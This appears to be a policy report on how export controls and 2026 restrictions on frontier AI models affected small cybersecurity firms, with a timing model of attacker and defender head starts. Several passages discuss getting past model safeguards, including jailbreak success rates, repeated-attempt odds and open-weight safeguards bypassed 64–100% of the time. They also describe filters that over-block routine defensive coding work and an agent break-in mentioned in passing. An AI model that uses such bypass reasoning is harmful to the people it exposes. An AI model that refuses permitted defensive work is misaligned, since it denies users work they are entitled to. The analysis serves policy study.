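The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They were worried about commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which governments had used against dissidents.

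The controls required a licence for systems that create, deliver or command spyware and for the technology to develop it, but not for the spyware itself. But the attack programs that researchers write to prove a flaw is real can fit the same definition. Explaining one to someone abroad could then count as exporting controlled technology. SC Media's *Unsuitable addendum* gives the example of an American researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and needs a licence before reporting it.

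The US Commerce Department published draft export rules in May 2015. Companies feared that the rules would cover penetration-testing products, which attack a customer's systems with permission, and even antivirus programs that update themselves, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. An industry coalition, whose objections Microsoft published, said that people responding to an attack would need a licence before sharing the information needed to fix a new flaw. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the language was vague and too broad, and would damage American cyber-defence companies.

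The objectors mostly shared the government's aim. According to Just Security, a legal website, the difficulty was writing rules that covered FinFisher but not information about flaws. The department issued 32 clarifications, which drew more objections. In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, said the United States would not implement the 2013 controls.

American defenders therefore never had to work under the draft, so their warnings about it were never tested. The European Union did apply the controls, from the end of 2014, but there seems to be no count of how many flaw reports they delayed. In 2015, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the controls. HP had plenty of lawyers, so legal uncertainty can deter large companies as well as small ones.

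Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, served on the American expert group that renegotiated the wording. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the 2013 language threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". But Yang's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Software Export Controls* reports that during the dispute she thought the situation was less dire than outsiders had been led to believe. Moussouris knows the text first-hand, but her company helps organisations handle flaw reports, so it benefits when people can share them freely. She also wrote the later account to oppose the June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models.

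In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the export licence requirement (Virus Bulletin, *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2017). The United States negotiated the change, according to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). The exemptions protect people who share information about flaws and attacks, but don't necessarily help a startup that sells penetration-testing tools abroad. The United States brought its own version of the controls into force in 2022, with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports.

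Export controls could mainly hinder companies that sold spyware openly, because criminals don't apply for licences. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The case suggests the rules helped prosecutors act against at least one seller, but other spyware companies stayed in business.

### Dangerous pathogens

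In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection, which shipped them. No law prohibited him from acquiring them. Congress then required laboratories that sent or received dangerous pathogens to register. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that held samples but hadn't transferred any didn't have to register.

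Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register all the listed pathogens they held, secure them and accept inspections. Staff had to pass a government security check. By the end of 2012, the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Many of these laboratories work on vaccines, treatments and tests, so the rules also applied to much of the research on defending against bioterrorism.

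Dias and colleagues (2010) compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) gives the number of papers per $1 million of American funding, from which the increase in cost per paper follows:

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper afterwards |
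|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

Something other than the laws must have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers. If it affected the other two fields equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even that remainder may be due in large part to new funding. The National Institutes of Health's spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. Suppose a field receives $10 million and publishes 170 papers each year, with each paper based on work that began three years earlier. If its funding jumps to $50 million, it will still publish 170 papers the next year. The ratio falls from 17 papers per million dollars to 3.4, almost exactly the drop for anthrax, although nobody has become less efficient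 and no rule has changed. The ratio would recover as the new work was published, so this lag could explain a fall in the first few years better than a lasting one.

The type of research may also have changed. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the nature of the research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Dias and colleagues also couldn't match grants to particular papers. These objections are sound, although Morse worked for the agency that helps enforce the rules and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original ones. The study is reasonable evidence that research became more expensive, but it can't show how much of the increase came from the laws.

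The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola still rose after 2002, as did the number of authors, and research spread to more institutions instead of concentrating in a few. New scientists joined the field, though many didn't stay. Collaboration with foreign researchers declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. More funding could easily have produced this growth despite the rules, so the growth doesn't show that the rules were harmless.

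According to interviews, the rules could slow the work by delaying access to laboratories and samples. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, got clearance to enter its most secure area in about a month. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months just to enter the area where they would train to work there, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army had extra rules of its own, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter waits.

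In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had paid for security upgrades with research money, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, so most seem to have objected only to how the rules worked.

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people at universities, public health laboratories and companies that develop medical countermeasures for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. Some institutions had stopped working with the listed pathogens because of the cost and paperwork, and many had cut staff or visiting scientists from their programmes. The researchers interviewed too few people to say how common this was, and they found little, if any, data on the vaccines or expertise the country might have lost.

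The original rules applied the same controls to every listed pathogen, although some were much more dangerous than others. In July 2010, the president ordered the government to identify the most dangerous ones. New rules in 2012, ten years after the main law, tightened security for a top tier that included anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Luiggi reports in *Newly blacklisted pathogens* that the change also removed some red tape for the rest.

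Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. They confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed that sample. This is reassuring, but there may have been few attempted thefts to prevent. A skilled person can also isolate many of these pathogens from nature. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher who already worked with anthrax, so registration and a one-time background check might not have stopped the attack that prompted them.

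### How the cases compare

The only direct evidence that small firms suffered more comes from the encryption case, and it is the committee's judgment after hearing from companies. Pathogen research became less concentrated, but government grants paid for much of it, so it provides little evidence of how a startup funded by investors would have coped. Berger and colleagues heard about one remedy, in which registered laboratories do regulated work for those that can't justify the expense themselves. This could help a small vaccine company, although the company would have to pay the other laboratory's prices and wait for a slot.

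Corrections to earlier controls were slow even when nobody opposed them. In February 1994, the American government promised to let travellers take encryption products abroad for their own use without a licence. The final rule took two years, and senior officials agreed that was far too long. Corrections to the Wassenaar controls, which needed every member's consent, took four years. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. If an approval law accidentally covered flaw reports or patches, defenders would need a regulator with the power to exempt them quickly, without waiting for the legislature.

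The main exemptions depended on the activity or the level of danger, not on a company's size. The encryption rules let banks use strong encryption for financial transactions, the Wassenaar members exempted flaw reports, and the pathogen rules became lighter for less dangerous organisms. An AI law could similarly exempt a protective activity, such as testing a patch. This would help a startup that wouldn't benefit from a revenue test because it depends on a larger company's model. But the exemption would have to be clear in advance. American-controlled firms abroad could usually get strong encryption, but the policy was unwritten, and sellers often couldn't find out beforehand whether a customer qualified.

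Controls were easiest to justify when the dangerous thing was hard to get elsewhere. Smallpox no longer circulates in nature, and even critics of the pathogen rules accepted that guarding the remaining samples makes a difference. Encryption was much harder to contain. By March 1996, one company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and people could copy software over the internet. A closed AI model on its developer's own computers is more like smallpox, at least until someone steals it or another developer releases an equivalent.

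## What happened to defenders when frontier models were restricted in 2026?

From April to October 2026, Anthropic itself chose to withhold its Mythos models from most small security firms. In June and July, the US government also held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models, for 18 days in one case and 13 in the other. Nobody seems to have measured how much business startups lost as a result, or whether the restrictions slowed repairs or led to more attacks. The best figures cover what the organisations selected for access found, and they suggest that defenders had a greater shortage of people to repair software than of tools to inspect it.

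### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised $4 million for open-source security groups and up to $100 million in free use of the model. Split equally among 50 members, the free use would be worth up to about $2 million each.

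On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it leaves out most defensive startups. A 12-person company that inspects other people's software could prevent a lot of harm, even though few people depend on its own code.

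Some smaller firms worked with the model or its findings in other ways. Anthropic had six independent security research firms check the model's findings. Anthropic also reported in May that the startup XBOW had tried the model and called it a "significant step up" on XBOW's test of web attacks.

Anthropic said it kept the group small partly because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so early access would give members time to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. The group's 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of them.

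Three of the launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products that compete with those of startups. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, a cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, complained in June that the programme's exclusivity kept Mythos from most defenders. A startup without the model has to explain to customers why it was left out, while competing with vendors that can say they have it. There don't seem to be any sales figures showing that the partners took business from startups, though, and at least one startup, AISLE, kept up technically, finding flaws in curl that Mythos had missed.

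On 6 October, 182 days after the launch, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its ordinary models. Smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers could now apply for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic aimed to answer within a few days, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Even without an approval law, Anthropic's own caution had delayed firms waiting since April for about twice as long as the 90-day review in the earlier examples.

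### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI gave access to far more people. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February and loosens a model's safeguards for users who prove their identity and do defensive work. On 14 April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wanted to reach defenders "large and small", and that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the expansion with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview.

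By October, both developers were sorting defenders into tiers:

| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified individuals and teams | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking flaws and patches |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, with stronger verification | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Small security firms, maintainers, researchers with a record of finding flaws, infrastructure operators of any size | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws |
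| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, after a review of a few weeks | Authorised attacks as well |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Glasswing members, and organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The widest range of work, with the fewest blocks |

A startup in OpenAI's middle tier probably missed little by not having the top-tier model. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the first version of that model mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable. OpenAI's partners included the venture-backed security companies Semgrep and Socket, as well as Cisco and Intel. OpenAI also gave selected open-source maintainers credits and access to Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws.

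But OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers who don't let it keep records of their use, especially those who reach the models through another company's platform. A startup that has promised its customers that nobody will store their code might have to break that promise or do without those models.

OpenAI's programme is good evidence that a developer can vet thousands of defenders instead of giving access only to giant companies. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could safely have done the same with Mythos, because OpenAI was mostly loosening the safeguards on models it already sold to the public.

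### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's members found flaws much faster than before. In about a month, they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. By the end of July, members had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws, including more than 33,000 serious ones. Todd notes that this last figure comes from a survey of only some of the members, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

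The results for open-source software are easier to check. Anthropic itself ran the model on more than 1,000 projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from the six outside firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

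Repairs came much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

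Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

The security firm VulnCheck describes the programme as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of those findings to anyone, so maintainers couldn't be expected to fix them. The 217 also looks low. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and projects usually publish a CVE when they have a fix. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight of the flaws it reported were still open in November.

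Attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. This could mean that they weren't attractive to attackers, or that defenders often repaired the dangerous ones in time.

By 22 May, Anthropic had also sent maintainers, at their request, 1,129 reports that no human had reviewed. In October it launched a scanning service that sends such reports to open-source projects that sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Skipping human review before sending removes one bottleneck but gives more work to the maintainers, who were already the other bottleneck. VulnCheck says that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess.

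People outside Glasswing were finding some of the same flaws. The number of findings listed as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Some may be flaws that Claude found twice. In other cases, someone else found the flaw first. For example, VulnCheck reports that AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, even with weaker models. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. The comparison isn't exact, because those flaws may have been easier or less serious, but it gives good reason to doubt that most defenders were held back by not having the newest model. If a flaw would have waited months for a patch anyway, finding it a few weeks late does less harm than it seems.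 Delayed access to a model does more harm when the finder can also make the repair, as Mozilla could, or as a startup can when a customer pays it to do both.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. This gave small firms their first chance to use a model of this class, but they lost access after three days.

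At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and officials feared that hostile actors could exploit it. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

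Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow weakness, and that less capable models already on the market could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the flaws at issue. The company was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read the research and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, also thought the order was unjustified.

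Officials had some reason for caution. Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, so if its safeguards had failed completely, anyone could have gained the abilities that Anthropic had spent two months restricting. Anthropic said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that someone was likely to find a much broader weakness eventually. A brief suspension while experts checked the report could have been reasonable. An order that took effect immediately, came without explanation and depended on users' nationality is harder to defend.

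The government allowed Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June it approved access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. The large, well-connected organisations therefore got the stronger model back five days before startups could use the weaker one.

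### What security professionals said

On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. Some signatories ran young companies, including Feross Aboukhadijeh of Socket. VulnCheck's chief executive signed too, although his company had been sceptical of what Anthropic's models had achieved.

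The signatories argued that defenders needed AI to fix flaws in old and new code before attackers found them. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They wanted rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions no greater than public safety required.

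Korman thought the letter contradicted itself. There is some tension in its argument, because if several other models are nearly as good, attackers gained little from Fable, but defenders also lost little when it went offline. The signatories could reply that small advantages add up over thousands of code reviews, and that the precedent worried them more than the loss of one model. That reply makes sense, but it is more about uncertainty than missing tools.

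AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* is a statement from a community of security researchers who had helped draft the letter. It adds that many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up with attackers, and that many of these developers aren't American citizens. An order aimed at foreigners would have excluded the non-citizens even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality.

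Senator Mark Warner criticized the order but wanted Congress to create a legal framework for testing and approving frontier models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He told the publication that export restrictions on these models might sometimes be justified, but that they needed clear rules and consistent standards.

### Twenty companies and GPT-5.6

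OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 companies that officials had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI proposed names and the government responded. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the companies, so we can't tell whether any were startups.

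The limit covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. Much of the official concern was about the model's skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step but objected that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from" cyber defenders and others.

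Sol would have been particularly useful to small firms. On one test of exploiting flaws, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. It also cost $30 per million tokens of output, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview. Output that cost $100 with Mythos Preview would therefore have cost about $8 with Sol. By that measure, small firms got something close to Mythos Preview on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, 93 days after Glasswing began. The government's request accounted for only 13 of those days. (One test is a narrow basis for this, and Sol's public version refuses some security work.)

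The 13 days also leave out the earlier part of the review, when OpenAI showed the model to officials for about a month before the preview. During the preview, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the process as a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. A large developer can manage this much contact with officials, but a startup with its own model would struggle to get even one such meeting.

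### Was this licensing?

The order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory licensing, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes both and reports critics' complaint that the system had no published criteria and no way to appeal.

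The sequence of events supports the critics. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei resisted. The export order then forced the company to withdraw it. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted the government's request, though it may have done so because it agreed with officials about the risk.

In one way the preview was stricter than a licence. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), whereas the FDA doesn't choose which hospitals may buy a drug it has approved. This matters more to startups than whether the system is called licensing, because a startup can fall behind if officials let its larger rivals go first. A complete ban would have been worse for security overall, since the preview let some defenders start early, but a ban could have been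 fairer to small firms.

The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give early access to political allies. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Published rules of that kind would help startups that have nobody in Washington to argue for them.

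### What 18 days can show

No one seems to have published measurements of how the June order affected startups' sales, the speed of repairs or the number of successful attacks. The evidence consists of statements from people who objected, many of whom sell security products.

Even a careful study might have missed a real effect. VulnCheck's count of flaws credited to Anthropic averages 63 a month, or about 38 in 18 days. If discoveries came at random, that number would typically vary by about 6 either way, so a fall of a sixth would be hard to tell from chance. A startup's smaller counts would be even less reliable. Any effect would also show up late, since maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos found, and researchers often wait 90 days before publishing one.

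Defenders also had substitutes. The order didn't restrict Anthropic's other models, so startups could use Opus 4.8, and Glasswing members presumably kept Mythos Preview. Startups could also switch to GPT-5.5. From 26 to 30 June, however, small firms couldn't get the newest model by switching providers, because the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 overlapped.

Fable had been on sale for only three days when the order shut it down, so few firms could have rebuilt a product around it. For most customers, the effect was closer to a late launch. The episode is therefore weak evidence about withdrawing a model that firms have relied on for a year, which could break their products. It is somewhat better evidence about the effects of a short review before release.

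The June restriction also differed from a standing approval rule in that nobody knew on 13 June whether Fable would return in a week, in a year or never. A startup deciding whether to hire engineers or sign a contract had to allow for all of these. Under a rule with a 30-day deadline, it could have planned around the date, so the uncertainty in June was probably worse than a predictable wait of the same length. But a standing rule would delay every new model instead of one. If a developer released four models a year and each waited 18 days, its customers would spend 72 days a year waiting for a model that was otherwise ready.

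The slower effects of a permanent rule wouldn't appear in 18 days. Investors don't abandon an industry that quickly, and founders who decide against starting a company leave no record. In both episodes, officials cleared the model within weeks, with some of the most senior people in government paying attention. A routine office with a long queue might take much longer.

### Stricter safeguards after the order

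Fable returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, because it preferred frustrating some users to missing an attack.

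In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so those that need the most help get the weaker answers. She thinks every American AI developer now has a reason to make its filters too sensitive, to avoid an export order of its own. Anthropic hasn't published how often the new filter stops harmless requests, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

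Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests could affect automated tools. Suppose a startup's flaw finder sends the model 200 requests each time it inspects a program, and the filter wrongly stops 2% of them. The chance of finishing an inspection without an interruption is 0.98^200, or about 2%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is 82%. One answer from an older model won't ruin an inspection, but it could cause the tool to miss an important flaw.

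Vetting defenders can reduce how often safeguards block their work. Reclaim Security, a company that helps customers repair flaws, joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program because a model's default safeguards can mistake defensive research for an attack. Todd describes a test of Anthropic's new access tiers on complicated attacks. The ordinary version blocked the first request every time, Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts, and Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34. A startup that attacks its customers' systems to test them would therefore need Red Team Access, which requires a review of a few weeks and isn't open to researchers working alone.

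### The cryptography dispute

In early December, the argument moved from models to research findings. According to Digg, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found using AI. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

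The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Secrecy is easier to justify for weaknesses in encryption methods than it was for most of the flaws that Mythos found. A project can patch a program in two weeks, but replacing an encryption method across the internet can take many years, and publishing an attack too early would leave everyone exposed until that was done. However, a small firm selling encrypted storage can't start replacing a method it doesn't know is weak, and the new safeguards could also stop it from using the best models to test its own product. It is too early to know whether either has happened. A list of which companies will hear about the weaknesses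 first, and when the rest will, would matter more to such a firm than whether the research pauses.

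## Would a delay at the frontier help attackers or defenders more?

A rule that keeps a new model from defenders may also keep it from attackers, so it could hurt startups without making the public less safe. The effect on safety depends on which side gets the ability first and how long it stays ahead. Open-weight models currently take about four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so a review of 30 or 90 days would usually end before attackers had an open-weight substitute. But if everyone has to wait for the review, defenders get no head start.

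### A timing model

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Counting in months from that day:

head start = month attackers gain the ability − month defenders gain it

A rule adds two months to defenders' head start if it delays attackers by five months and defenders by three, but doesn't change it if both are delayed by three.

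The table is based on three assumptions: someone bypasses the model's safeguards as soon as it is public, so attackers can use it for attacks; the rule doesn't bind open-weight developers abroad, one of whom publishes an equivalent model at month 7; and defenders keep using the closed model.

| Case | Defenders get it | Attackers get it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |
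| Three-month hold for everyone | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
| Three-month hold, with immediate access for chosen defenders | Month 0 on the list, month 3 off it | Month 3 | Three months on the list, none off it |
| Nine-month hold for everyone | Month 9 | Month 7 | Minus two months |

In the third case, a 12-person security company left off the list gets access at the same time as attackers, as it would under an open release, but three months after the listed vendors. A longer hold extends the listed vendors' head start only until month 7. Each month of the hold beyond the seventh leaves the small company without an ability that attackers already have.

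Defenders could eliminate the two-month deficit in the last case by switching to the open-weight model as soon as it appears. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A startup whose customers won't accept a Chinese model might not be able to switch.

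### How well safeguards hold attackers back

The assumption that attackers can misuse a model as soon as it is released is pessimistic for a closed model, and dropping it changes the answer a lot. If safeguards held until seven months after the original release date, releasing on that date would give every defender a seven-month head start, and a three-month delay would cut it to four. But if the safeguards would have failed on the first day, and a three-month review made them hold until the seven-month mark, the delay would give every defender a four-month head start instead of none. A review could therefore help even the small firms that have to wait for it, provided it makes the safeguards much better.

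Safeguards are improving. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds could be much lower, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one, and the developer can close the account. A full attack also needs many useful answers, not just one.

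Open-weight models offer much weaker protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outsiders had a similar experience with GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models.

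Safeguards can also keep a model's abilities from defenders. In August, OpenAI set up two tiers of its Daybreak programme for security teams. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The lower tier's version answered 2%, and the upper tier's model answered 95%. A startup in the lower tier therefore got little help from the new model with this kind of work.

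### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

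On 70 short hacking tasks run by AISI, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them.

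Later measurements agree fairly well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many hacking tests and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

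The estimated lag varies a lot by model and by measure. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, which would make the lag on this skill about five months. If Barry counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, however, the index places the model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

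These lags are measured from one model's release to another's, but the timing model starts when training ends. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited preview. Adding a month or two for pre-release testing puts the open-weight equivalent between month 5 and month 9, so month 7 is a reasonable middle guess. But a 90-day review that began after two months of the developer's own testing would end at month 5, leaving little or no room for a backlog before the open-weight equivalent could arrive.

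A rule that held back a closed model might also delay its open-weight equivalent. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security writes that Chinese models have improved partly by distilling American ones, which means training on their answers. She adds that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models didn't slow Chinese developers, who carried on with GPT-5.5 and others. A rule that delayed every new American model would take away those substitutes. If it pushed the open-weight equivalent from month 7 to month 10, a nine-month hold would no longer leave defenders behind, because both sides would get the ability at month 9. Nobody seems to have measured how much open-weight developers depend on distillation.

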